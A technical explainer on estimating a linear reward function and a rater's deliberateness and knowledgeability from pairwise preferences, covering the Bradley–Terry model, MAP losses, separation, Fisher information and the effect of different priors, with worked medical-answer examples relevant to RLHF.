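# Estimating a reward function and a rater's reliability from pairwise preferences by approximate Bayesian inference

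## What is being estimated, and from what data?

Preference-based reward learning infers what people value from their choices between pairs of options. It produces a reward function, which assigns each option a number and so can rank options that nobody has compared. Developers of language models depend on it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pairs of model outputs, engineers fit a reward function to the choices, and the model is trained further to produce outputs with high reward. Raters make mistakes, so a Bayesian treatment estimates the rater's reliability along with the reward function and tracks the uncertainty in both.

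A dataset might contain two hundred medical questions, each with two answers written by a language model and a rater's click on the one she prefers. A row records only the two answers and the click, not scores, reasons or how long she looked. Rows where she clicked without really reading look the same as rows where she read both answers carefully but chose the worse one because she holds a false belief about the subject.

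Before any arithmetic can start, each answer needs a description in numbers, its feature vector a. Real systems may use hundreds of features computed by a neural network. Two are enough here: the accuracy of the medical claims and the polish of the prose, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features,

reward = a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂,

and the reward vector θ, which holds the true weights, is the main thing to estimate. Suppose that θ = (2, 1), so that accuracy counts for twice as much as polish. Answer A is accurate but clumsy, with features (0.9, 0.2), and earns 2.0. Answer B reads beautifully and gets half the facts wrong. Its features are (0.4, 0.8) and it earns 1.6. A is the better answer by 0.4.

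The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to link rewards to choices. It says that the probability that someone prefers A to B is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, where z is A's reward minus B's. This probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, and rises to 0.88 when A's reward is higher by 2 and 0.98 when it is higher by 4.

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, put these pieces into a full account of how such a dataset comes about, with a fallible rater in the middle of it:

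1. The true reward vector θ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ0 and covariance Σ0. The mean is the best guess before any data, and the covariance expresses how loose a guess it is.
2. The rater has her own version of the weights, w (ϑ in their notation). It comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/λ² in each dimension.
3. The two options in each comparison come independently from a fixed distribution over the available options.
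4. The rater prefers the option with features a to the option with features b with probability σ(β (a − b)·w).

In their paper, the last rule is a ratio, exp(β a·w) / (exp(β a·w) + exp(β b·w)), and dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives the logistic form. If x is the features of the option she preferred minus the features of the one she rejected, then the probability of the answer she gave on any row is σ(β x·w), whichever option she preferred.

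θ does not appear in step 4. The rater chooses according to w, which is drawn once and stays the same for all two hundred rows. The fixed distribution in step 3 matters because it means that a pair's presence in the file carries no information about θ. This would not hold if someone had picked the pairs based on their quality.

In the paper's wider setting, Agnihotri and colleagues use the comparisons to give an online learning algorithm a head start before a user provides numerical scores, one at a time. They grant that numerical scores generally carry more information than comparisons, but comparisons are less noisy and easier to pool over many raters, and developers already have a lot of them.

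### Two ways of being unreliable

The parameter β is the rater's deliberateness, which measures how consistently her choices follow w. At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, and as β goes to infinity the probability that she chooses against w goes to zero. The parameter λ is her knowledgeability, which governs how close her weights w are to the true weights θ. As λ goes to infinity, w approaches θ.

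When comparing answers A and B, a rater with the true weights and β = 10 prefers A with probability σ(10 × 0.4) = σ(4), or about 98%.

Suppose the rater is instead a careless expert, a specialist at the end of a long shift. He knows the subject, with λ = 100, so each of his weights typically differs from the true value by about 0.01. But he is skimming, so his β is 0.5 and he prefers A with probability σ(0.2), or 55%.

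The third rater is attentive but cannot check the medical claims, and she has come to treat fluent prose as a sign of competence. Her β is 10, her λ is 1, and her weights are w = (0.5, 2). These weights give A a reward of 0.85 and B a reward of 1.8, so she almost always makes the wrong choice and prefers B. The probability that she prefers A is σ(−9.5), or about 1 in 13,000.

The difference matters because collecting more comparisons averages out carelessness but reinforces an error in w. The tired specialist's carelessness adds independent noise to each choice. Over a thousand comparisons like this one, he would pick A about 550 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority would be right by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The third rater's error is in w, which all her choices share, so she would pick B all thousand times. A quality check that repeats questions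 and looks for contradictions would flag the specialist, even though his answers are informative in aggregate, and would give the third rater a perfect score. Models with a single reliability number per rater have trouble representing this difference.

A low λ can also reflect a difference in preferences rather than a misinformed rater. Agnihotri and colleagues offer a second reading, in which θ belongs to one particular user and the comparisons come from the general population. λ then measures how well that user's preferences agree with everyone else's.

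### Where the parts come from

The idea that inconsistent judgments can yield a measurement is almost a century old. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples several times does not always give the same answer. He treated each impression as varying randomly around a typical value, and inferred the distance between two typical values from how often one specimen beat the other. In his simplest case, all impressions are equally variable, and if a specimen wins 76% of its comparisons with another, its typical value exceeds the other's by one standard deviation of a single impression. The logistic model uses the same reasoning with a different curve in place of his normal one.

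Thurstone was more cautious about assuming normality for a group of judges than for an individual. He thought the assumption safe for a group, provided that prejudices about particular aspects of the specimen did not divide the judges in some unusual way. A fixed preference for polish over accuracy is such a prejudice, and his law has no separate parameter for it.

The logistic version is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each item has a positive worth, and the probability that it wins is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. This equals σ of the difference between the logarithms of the worths, as the documentation of Genstat, a statistics package, explains. Bradley's survey *Paired Comparisons* named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications. A separate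 worth for each item is enough to rank items in a league table, but it can't be used to score an answer that nobody has judged yet. Using features to do this is also an old idea. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's worth is a linear function of measured variables, so this logarithm is the same as the linear reward.

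The two-parameter rater is much newer. Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, introduced β and λ together as measures of "competence". Their expert picks one action from all the available actions, rather than comparing pairs, with probability proportional to exp(β a·w), and the dataset also records the resulting reward. They credit Beliaev and colleagues (2022) with first stressing the expert's competence, in a model where the expert takes the best action with some fixed probability and otherwise acts at random. That earlier expert knows θ perfectly, which Hao and colleagues consider unrealistic. Agnihotri and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the 2023 paper, kept the rater model but had the rater compare pairs, and removed the rewards from the offline data. *Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) uses β where each action changes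 the situation for the next, and Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), extends the rater model to comparisons of whole sequences of actions.

### From clicks to a posterior, and why there is no formula for it

For now we treat β and λ as known, which leaves θ and w to estimate. Agnihotri and colleagues also treat β as known when they set up the method, and estimate it only in their experiments. To apply Bayes' rule to θ and w, we need a prior and a likelihood.

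The prior is the belief about the unknowns before the data. Steps 1 and 2 of the generative story supply it:

p(θ, w) = Normal(θ; μ0, Σ0) × Normal(w; θ, I/λ²),

where Normal(·; m, S) is the normal density with mean m and covariance S, and I is the identity matrix. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded choices D given the unknowns. Given w, the clicks are independent of one another, so for N comparisons it is a product:

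p(D | θ, w) = σ(β x₁·w) × σ(β x₂·w) × … × σ(β x_N·w).

There is no θ on the right-hand side. The clicks bear on w directly, and on θ only because w lies somewhere near it. The posterior is the belief after the data,

p(θ, w | D) = p(D | θ, w) p(θ, w) / p(D),

and the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the pair (θ, w) at which this is highest. Since p(D) does not depend on θ or w, one can find the peak without knowing it, by minimising the negative logarithm of the numerator, which serves as a loss function. The height and spread of the posterior are another matter. For those one needs p(D), and p(D) is an integral over every possible θ and w.

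The integral would be easy if the rater gave scores with normal noise instead of clicks. The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is quadratic, so a normal prior and a normal likelihood give a normal posterior whose mean and covariance can be written down. A prior is called conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family. The logarithm of σ(β x·w) is not quadratic. It is almost flat where w strongly favours the rater's choice and falls almost linearly where w strongly opposes it. When a few dozen of these terms are added to the quadratic log prior, the posterior belongs to no standard family. With one weight, a standard normal prior and a single choice by a very deliberate rater, the posterior is close to half a bell curve, which no normal distribution resembles. Hao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the sum of exponentials in the denominator of the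 choice rule.

What one mostly wants is the posterior of θ alone, and that takes an integral over w:

p(θ | D) ∝ Normal(θ; μ0, Σ0) × ∫ Normal(w; θ, I/λ²) ∏ₙ σ(β xₙ·w) dw.

Agnihotri and colleagues write this posterior more loosely, as a product over comparisons of the probability of each choice given θ. Strictly, that holds only when λ is infinite. Otherwise, because a single w generates every click in the file, the clicks share the rater's error and are dependent given θ, so the product has to stay inside the integral. The careless expert and the misinformed rater differ in the same way.

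Hao and colleagues check their approximation in a problem with two features by computing a nearly exact posterior on a grid of possible weights. With a hundred grid points per axis, the grid has ten thousand points for two features and 10⁴⁰ for twenty, so this method works only in small problems.

The posterior has no closed form because the model combines a normal distribution over the rater's weights with a logistic choice rule. The normal distribution is a natural way to express that these weights lie near the true ones, with a spread of 1/λ. The Bradley–Terry model can have a closed form with a different prior, such as the conjugate prior that Davidson and Solomon (1973) used for the worths of individual items in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*.

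### What a posterior is for

The MAP estimate is much easier to get, but it doesn't include the uncertainty in the fitted weights. Suppose those weights put answer A ahead of answer B by 0.4. If the posterior standard deviation of that gap is 0.1, A is almost certainly better. If it is 1, and the posterior is roughly normal, the chance that A is better is about 66%, and a developer who trains a language model hard on the difference is training it largely on a guess.

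The spread of the posterior also helps decide which data to collect next. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, presents two ways to use it. Pure exploration asks about the pair whose preference probability varies most across the posterior. This may not be the pair with a predicted probability nearest one half, since two answers can be a well-established tie, and another comparison of them would add little. Thompson sampling draws a single θ from the posterior, acts as if it were true, observes the outcome and updates the posterior. While the posterior is wide, the draws differ a lot and the algorithm tries many options; as it narrows, the choices vary less. Agnihotri and colleagues use the comparisons for this purpose, to form the starting posterior for an algorithm that then learns from scores.

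All of this uncertainty depends on what we assume about the rater. If the rater who loves polish judges the two hundred medical comparisons and we assume λ = 100, the posterior for θ is narrow and centered near her mistaken weights, w. If we assume λ = 1 for the same clicks, the posterior stays wide, because the true weights could still be a unit or so away from w in any direction, however precisely we estimate w.

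## What does a comparison tell us about the reward?

Taking the negative logarithm of the likelihood turns its product of factors σ(β xₙ·w), one per comparison, into a sum, which serves as the loss:

L(w) = Σₙ −log σ(β xₙ·w) = Σₙ log(1 + exp(−β xₙ·w)).

The w with the lowest loss makes the clicks most probable. This maximum-likelihood estimate uses the clicks but no prior. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this pairwise loss because developers use it to fit reward models. They assume linear rewards and fix β at 1.

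Each comparison adds log(1 + e^(−z)) to the loss, where z = β x·w is the log-odds of the rater's choice under w. If both options have the same reward under w, z is 0 and the comparison adds 0.69. If the chosen option has the higher reward and z = 4, the comparison adds 0.02, and if it has the lower reward and z = −4, the comparison adds 4.02.

Write pₙ = σ(β xₙ·w) for the fitted probability of the nth observed choice. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so the gradient of the loss is

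∇L(w) = −β Σₙ (1 − pₙ) xₙ.

Each comparison pulls w in the direction of its own feature difference, with a strength proportional to 1 − pₙ. A choice that w already makes 99% probable hardly pulls at all. At the minimum the pulls cancel. Differentiating once more gives the curvature,

H(w) = β² Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙxₙᵀ.

Along any direction v, this curvature equals β² Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)(xₙ·v)², which is a sum of squares with positive weights and so can't be negative. The loss is therefore convex in w when β is known, and a descent method can't get stuck in a false minimum. (When β is unknown too, this guarantee fails.)

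A simple example has one feature and 20 pairs of options, each differing by one unit. A rater with β = 1 prefers the higher option 15 times, so x is +1 in 15 rows and −1 in five. The gradient is 20σ(w) − 15, which is zero when σ(w) = 0.75, or w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At this value, the predicted frequency matches the observed one. The loss is 11.2, against 13.9 at w = 0, and the curvature is 20 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 3.75. The usual large-sample standard error is one over the square root of the curvature, or 0.52, about half the estimate. For a rater with β = 2, the same choices would give an estimate of 0.55, because they determine only the product of β and w.

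### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends on the options only through x. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any choice probability, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of the reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that such models identify rewards only up to an additive shift, which leaves differences in reward unchanged.

The same applies to any direction v in which no pair differs. If xₙ·v = 0 in every row, then moving w along v changes neither the loss nor the gradient, and the curvature along v is zero. For example, if the two medical answers in every pair were equally accurate, the clicks would provide information about the weight on polish but none about the weight on accuracy, no matter how many clicks were collected.

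Zhu and colleagues give the example of two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them leaves the first weight unknown. We don't need that weight to choose between these two options, but we do need it when the fitted reward has to score a new answer that differs in the first feature.

### Votes and contradictions

For small β, every z is close to zero, where log(1 + e^(−z)) is nearly the straight line 0.69 − z/2. The loss becomes roughly

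L(w) ≈ 0.69 N − (β/2)(x₁ + … + x_N)·w,

and the only thing that matters about the dataset is the sum of its feature differences. Every comparison counts as a vote for its own direction, whatever the other comparisons look like. In the example with 20 pairs, the sum is 15 − 5 = 10 net votes. A straight line has no lowest point, so the votes alone don't settle how large w should be. That comes from the next term in the expansion, z²/8. Including it gives w = 1.0 in the example, already close to the exact 1.10, even though β = 1 is not especially small.

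*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) works out this limit for options that each have their own reward. The fit reduces to least squares on the observed log-odds, and when raters compare all pairs equally often, each option's score is in effect its total log-odds against the others. The resulting ranking can be wrong if the rater's care varies from pair to pair. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the majority prefers the better option in every pair. But the log-odds for B over C are five times those for A over B or A over C, so B's total is twice A's and the fit ranks B first.

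For large β, log(1 + e^(−z)) is close to zero when z is positive and close to −z when z is negative. Agreements with the rater then add almost nothing to the loss, while each contradiction adds about β times the amount by which w scores the rejected option above the chosen one. With β = 10 and w = 1, the five contradictions in the example would add 50 to the loss, whereas the total loss at w = 0 is only 13.9. The estimate shrinks to ln 3 / 10 ≈ 0.11. This is reasonable, since a very careful rater who makes five mistakes in twenty must have been comparing options of almost equal value. But if we assume that the rater is careful, a few misclicks can distort the estimate a lot. With 19 agreements and one contradiction, the estimate is 0.29, and without the contradiction it is infinite.

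### When the estimate runs off to infinity

If the rater prefers the higher option all 20 times, the loss at β = 1 is 20 log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 6.3 at w = 1, 0.13 at w = 5 and 0.0009 at w = 10. The loss keeps falling as w grows but never reaches zero, so no finite w minimises it. The same happens with many features if some w ranks every pair as the rater did, because doubling that w raises the fitted probability of every choice. Statisticians call this complete separation. In quasi-complete separation, some w contradicts none of the choices but ties some of the pairs, and the estimate still diverges.

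Albert and Anderson settled the general case for logistic regression in 1984. Candès and Sur (2018) describe their theorem in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. A finite estimate exists exactly when the data overlap, meaning that every nonzero weight vector w contradicts at least one of the observed choices.

For league tables, where each item has its own worth and there are no features, the condition dates from 1957. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit it to Ford, who showed that finite estimates exist if and only if the teams can't be split into two groups such that one group won every game between them. If we draw an arrow from each team to every team it has beaten, Ford's condition means that we can get from any team to any other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison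 of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) identifies this property as strong connectivity. A chain of games linking all the teams isn't enough, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, because an unbeaten team can have an infinite estimate even if it has played every other team.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a finite estimate exists. If the comparisons link all n items, each pair that meets is compared at least L times, and the items' worths differ by at most a factor of κ, this probability is at least 1 − n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L. For ten items, 27 comparisons per pair raise the bound to 95% when κ = 3, but 379 are needed when κ = 50. The bound is conservative because it requires an upset in every pair. κ is the exponential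 of β times the largest reward gap, so a more deliberate rater (one with a higher β) makes a finite estimate harder to get.

Having many features makes separation more likely. For normally distributed features and large datasets, Candès and Sur show that separation becomes almost certain once the ratio of features to observations passes a sharp threshold. The threshold is one half when the labels are coin flips, a case that Cover had solved earlier. So if a rater clicks at random through 200 comparisons and each answer has well over 100 features, some w will almost certainly fit every click perfectly. The threshold falls towards zero as the labels depend more strongly on the features. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the predicted boundary closely matched the observed one.

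Software often gives no clear warning of this. Butler and Whelan observe that an iterative solver usually hits its iteration limit because some estimates don't exist. They first find the outcomes with a fitted probability of 0 or 1 by following the arrows between teams, then fit the strengths with the remaining games. Zhu and colleagues instead confine the weights to a ball of fixed radius. In the Bayesian method, the prior also limits the weights, but more gently, by penalizing large ones.

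### A perfect rater is not the most informative one

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two teachers who compare A with the slightly worse B. A perfectly rational teacher always picks A, so their choices show that A is better but not by how much. A teacher who confuses options of similar value sometimes picks B, and the frequency of these mistakes shows that the gap is small.

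The Fisher information in one comparison is the expected curvature of its loss, which measures how precisely the comparison determines the reward gap Δ. It equals β² p(1 − p), where p = σ(βΔ), as Xing also derives. Raising β makes the log-odds more sensitive to the gap, which increases the factor β², but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). For large β, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth in β². For a fixed nonzero gap, setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives u·tanh(u/2) = 2, where u = βΔ. The information is therefore greatest at u ≈ 2.4, where the rater picks the better option about 92% of the time.

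| β × gap | Better option chosen | Mistakes per 100 | Information per comparison × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 8 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At the peak, 100 comparisons of the same pair determine the gap to within about 15%. At β × gap = 1, they determine it to within 23%. At β × gap = 10, the rater will almost certainly make no mistakes in 100 comparisons, so the estimate diverges. The tired specialist from the medical example is in the first row, and a rater with the true weights and β = 10 is in the fourth.

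The peak applies only to learning the size of the gap. More deliberate raters always make it easier to learn which option has the higher reward. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to tell a gap of +Δ from one of −Δ. To do this with an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 82 comparisons for the tired specialist, and a simple majority vote needs about 270. For a rater at the peak, the bound is one comparison.

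A simulation by Barnett and colleagues shows this division of labour. They had 21 simulated teachers, with known β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4, compare restaurants described by three features. At each of 100 steps, an algorithm picked the teacher whose answer it expected to improve the estimate most. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher. The algorithm first picked teachers with high β to learn the sign of the reward differences, then teachers with lower β to learn their size. The reward gaps in this simulation are typically tens of units, so the most rational teachers were far past the peak. With smaller gaps, the advantage of a less rational teacher would shrink or vanish.

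The same arithmetic applies to choosing pairs. The course slides from Stanford describe comparisons with a predicted probability near 0.5 as the most informative, which is right when the feature differences have a fixed size. If one can also choose the size of the difference, x, the information about a single weight is β²x²p(1 − p), which again peaks at a 92% prediction. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives a similar result for a one-variable logistic regression with unknown slope and intercept, where the best observations are at log-odds of ±1.54, or probabilities of 18% and 82%. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* explains that finding the optimum requires good initial estimates of the parameters, because the optimum is a value of the log-odds, which depend on those parameters.

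A single pairwise choice carries almost no information about how much better one option is than the other. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task in which the experimenter knows the true difference. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The second figure is so low mostly because either bar was equally likely to be the closer one. Information about size has to come from the pattern over many choices or from other data, such as response times, which carried 0.035 bits about it. The task was perceptual, so these figures may not transfer to judgments of text.

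Preference datasets seldom contain such a pattern for any one pair. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that they typically include each pair only once, and that repeating a pair doesn't help when everyone agrees. Nearly all raters would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly all would prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. A linear reward can partly avoid this problem because pairs share features, but only if the dataset also includes close calls, such as pairs in which a small loss of accuracy comes with a large gain in polish. The raters' split on those pairs determines the relative weights of accuracy and polish.

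Even when the estimates are finite, near-unanimous choices make them sensitive to small changes in the choice probabilities. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes a case with three options, in which raters prefer the first to the third with probability 0.99 and the third to the second with probability 0.02. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that they prefer the first to the second with probability 0.67. If the 0.99 were really 0.98, a difference too small to detect with a few dozen comparisons, the implied probability would drop to 0.50.

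### How far off can the estimate be?

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate for linear rewards. With n comparisons and d features, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)),

where C is a constant and the error is the root-mean-square mistake in the predicted reward gaps over the pairs in the dataset. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The quantity γ is p(1 − p) again, at log-odds of LB, where L is the maximum length of an option's feature vector and B is the radius of the ball that contains the weights. It is 0.20 for LB = 1, but 0.0066 for LB = 5 and 0.000045 for LB = 10, so the bound gets worse roughly exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows. That is a worst case, which treats every pair as though it were as lopsided as LB permits. A dataset with plenty of close calls will do much better.

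This guarantee has two practical limits. Zhu and colleagues assume that the rater's reward is the true one, so in the two-parameter model their result bounds the error in w but not the distance from w to θ. The error measure also covers only the kinds of pairs in the dataset, while a developer who trains a language model on the fitted reward searches for the highest-scoring answers, including ones unlike any the raters saw.

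Zhu and colleagues prove that this second problem can be serious. They construct a case with four options in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. The loss comes from options that the comparisons barely cover, since overestimating the reward of one of them is enough to get it picked. They instead rank options by a pessimistic value, the lowest reward consistent with a confidence region around the estimate. In the same case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

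## What do the priors add to the loss?

The pairwise loss depends only on w, and θ enters through the two normal densities that make up the prior. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of a normal density is half the squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance. Adding these two pieces to the pairwise loss gives the joint MAP loss,

J(θ, w) = Σₙ log(1 + exp(−β xₙ·w)) + (λ²/2)‖θ − w‖² + ½(θ − μ0)ᵀ Σ0⁻¹ (θ − μ0),

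and the MAP estimate is the pair (θ, w) that minimises it. The omitted constants depend on λ and Σ0 but not on θ or w, so they don't move the minimum while λ is fixed. (They matter again once λ has to be estimated.)

This is Lemma 5.1 of Agnihotri and colleagues without one term, ½(R − a·θ)², which their full loss includes for each numerical score R that arrives during the online phase. Including this term amounts to assuming that the noise in the scores has variance 1. The lemma's printed formula has a minus sign in front of an unbracketed sum, so someone implementing it could easily give the logarithm the wrong sign. The proof in their appendix has the signs right and agrees with the pairwise loss above.

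*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of the rater and the same normal prior on θ for comparisons of whole action sequences, and computes its final recommended policy from a MAP estimate.

### Two springs in a row

At the minimum, the derivatives of J with respect to w and θ are both zero, which gives

β Σₙ (1 − pₙ) xₙ = λ²(w − θ) = Σ0⁻¹(θ − μ0).

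The left-hand side is the pull of the clicks on w, as in the pairwise loss. The middle expression is the force of a spring with stiffness λ² that connects w to θ, and the right-hand side is the force of a second spring that connects θ to the prior mean. As the clicks pull w away from the prior mean, w pulls θ with it, and the second spring resists. The springs are connected in series, so both carry the same force.

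In the example with one feature, 20 pairs and β = 1, the rater preferred the higher option 15 times. Suppose that θ has a standard normal prior, N(0, 1), and that the rater is perfectly knowledgeable, so w = θ. The loss is then lowest where 15 − 20σ(θ) = θ, which gives θ = 0.88, compared with 1.10 without a prior. If λ = 1 instead, the loss penalizes (w − θ)² and θ² equally, so θ is half of w. The minimum is then at w = 0.97 and θ = 0.49.

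The force balance can be rearranged as θ = μ0 + β Σ0 Σₙ (1 − pₙ) xₙ, which also shows what happens to weights that the comparisons give no information about. If Σ0 is diagonal and no pair differs in accuracy, the estimated weight on accuracy equals its prior mean. If Σ0 includes a correlation between accuracy and polish, comparisons that shift the weight on polish also shift the weight on accuracy, only because of that assumed correlation.

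The prior also keeps estimates from diverging to infinity. The pairwise loss can't fall below zero, while the squared penalties grow without limit, so a finite minimum always exists, and it is unique because J is strictly convex. When the perfectly knowledgeable rater prefers the higher option all 20 times, the estimate is 2.13. But this number depends heavily on the prior. If the prior standard deviation were 10 rather than 1, the same choices would give 5.83.

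### Solving for θ first

Given w, the loss is quadratic in θ, so we can solve for θ exactly:

θ = μ0 + Σ0 (Σ0 + I/λ²)⁻¹ (w − μ0).

Substituting this back into J leaves a loss in w alone,

J(w) = Σₙ log(1 + exp(−β xₙ·w)) + ½(w − μ0)ᵀ (Σ0 + I/λ²)⁻¹ (w − μ0).

This is ordinary penalised logistic regression, with a normal prior on w that has mean μ0 and covariance Σ0 + I/λ². The two covariances add because w is θ plus an independent error. Standard software can estimate w with this prior, and shrinking the result linearly towards μ0 then gives the estimate of θ. With d features, this means optimising d numbers rather than 2d.

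With one feature, μ0 = 0, and a prior variance of 1 for θ, the shrinkage factor is λ²/(1 + λ²). The table shows how the assumed knowledgeability changes the estimates from the 15 out of 20 clicks.

| λ | Prior variance of w | Estimate of w | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

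As trust in the rater falls, the two estimates move in opposite directions. The prior on w loosens, so the fit follows her clicks more closely, but less of the fitted w carries over to θ. Collecting more clicks doesn't help much. With λ = 1 and 150 out of 200 choices for the higher option, the estimate of θ rises only from 0.49 to 0.54, and it cannot exceed 0.55 as long as she chooses the higher option 75% of the time.

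### Distrust shortens the estimate but can't correct it

Suppose there are several features, μ0 = 0, and the prior is isotropic, meaning that Σ0 = s²I. The shrinkage step then multiplies every weight by the same factor, s²/(s² + 1/λ²), so the estimate of θ points in the same direction as the estimate of w and ranks all options in the same order. The step only shortens the estimate, and it does so more when λ is smaller.

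The attentive rater who overvalues polish has weights (0.5, 2), while the true weights are (2, 1). After enough comparisons, the fit recovers her weights almost exactly. With s = 1 and λ = 1, the estimate of θ is (0.25, 1), so polish still counts four times as much as accuracy, and the polished but inaccurate answer B scores higher than the accurate answer A, 0.90 to 0.43. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is about (0.005, 0.02), and B still wins. A small λ allows for a large gap between the rater's weights and the true ones, but it makes errors in every direction equally likely, so the best estimate of θ remains proportional to her apparent weights.

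With few comparisons, the penalty affects the direction of w as well as its length. Distrusting the rater weakens the penalty, which can rotate the estimate slightly. The rotation is towards the rater's own preferences, because a weaker penalty lets the estimate fit her clicks more closely.

Getting closer to the truth takes information beyond the rater's preferences. Suppose the developer already expects accuracy to matter and sets μ0 = (2, 0). With s = 1 and λ = 1, the estimate is the midpoint between μ0 and the rater's weights, (1.25, 1), and A scores higher than B, 1.33 to 1.30. Unequal prior variances can also correct the estimate. With μ0 back at zero and a variance of 4 for accuracy and 0.25 for polish, the rater's (0.5, 2) becomes (0.4, 0.4), because the tighter prior shrinks the weight on polish more. Both corrections come from the developer's prior beliefs, and a developer with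 the opposite beliefs would have made the estimate worse.

Numerical scores can provide this information from data. Their term in the full loss depends on θ directly rather than through w. Because the term is quadratic in θ, the elimination works as before, with μ0 and Σ0 replaced by the mean and covariance of θ given the scores. Even a few scores for answers that trade accuracy against polish can reveal the direction of the rater's error, which her own comparisons could not reveal, however many she made.

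### Other shapes for the prior

A normal prior is convenient but not required. A Laplace prior has density proportional to exp(−|θ|/b) for each weight, so it adds the absolute penalty |θ|/b to the loss. The slope of a squared penalty shrinks to zero as the weight approaches zero, but the slope of the absolute penalty keeps a magnitude of 1/b, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the loss from the clicks at a rate greater than 1/b. The resulting estimates are sparse, meaning that many weights are zero, which suits a problem with hundreds of features of which only a few are likely to matter. Whether a sparse estimate is suitable depends on the choice of features, since a reward that uses only two handwritten features may use all the features computed by a neural network.

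With a Laplace prior on θ and an imperfect rater, we can still eliminate θ, but the shrinkage is no longer linear. The estimate of θ is w with each weight moved towards zero by 1/(bλ²), and any weight smaller in size than that set to zero. With a prior variance of 1 and λ = 1, this distance is 1.41, so the polish lover's weights of (0.5, 2) become (0, 0.59). The sparse prior changes the direction of the estimate, but it does so by setting the weight on accuracy, the feature she undervalued, to zero. In the one-feature example, the estimate of w is 0.88 and the estimate of θ is exactly zero, although the rater preferred the higher option 15 times out of 20.

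We can also put the prior on a choice probability. Suppose that before seeing any clicks, we consider every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible for the probability that the rater prefers the higher option. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) shows that a uniform prior on a probability implies a logistic distribution for the corresponding score. For one weight at β = 1, this prior adds the penalty log(1 + e^w) + log(1 + e^(−w)), which is the loss from two made-up comparisons, one going each way. The estimate is therefore the same as if the rater had preferred the higher option 16 times out of 22, which gives ln(16/6) = 0.98.

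Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, describes the same method for league tables. Each team plays fictitious games against an imaginary team of fixed strength, with η wins and η losses, where η doesn't have to be a whole number. Setting η = 1 gives the uniform prior, and η = 0 gives no prior. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that with these games every team has a win and a loss against a common opponent. The network is therefore strongly connected, which is Ford's condition for a finite estimate.

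The table compares the priors for a perfectly knowledgeable rater with β = 1, according to how often she prefers the higher option.

| Prior on the weight | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.58 |
| Logistic (uniform on the probability) | 0.18 | 0.98 | 3.04 |
| Normal, variance 3.3 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 3.03 |

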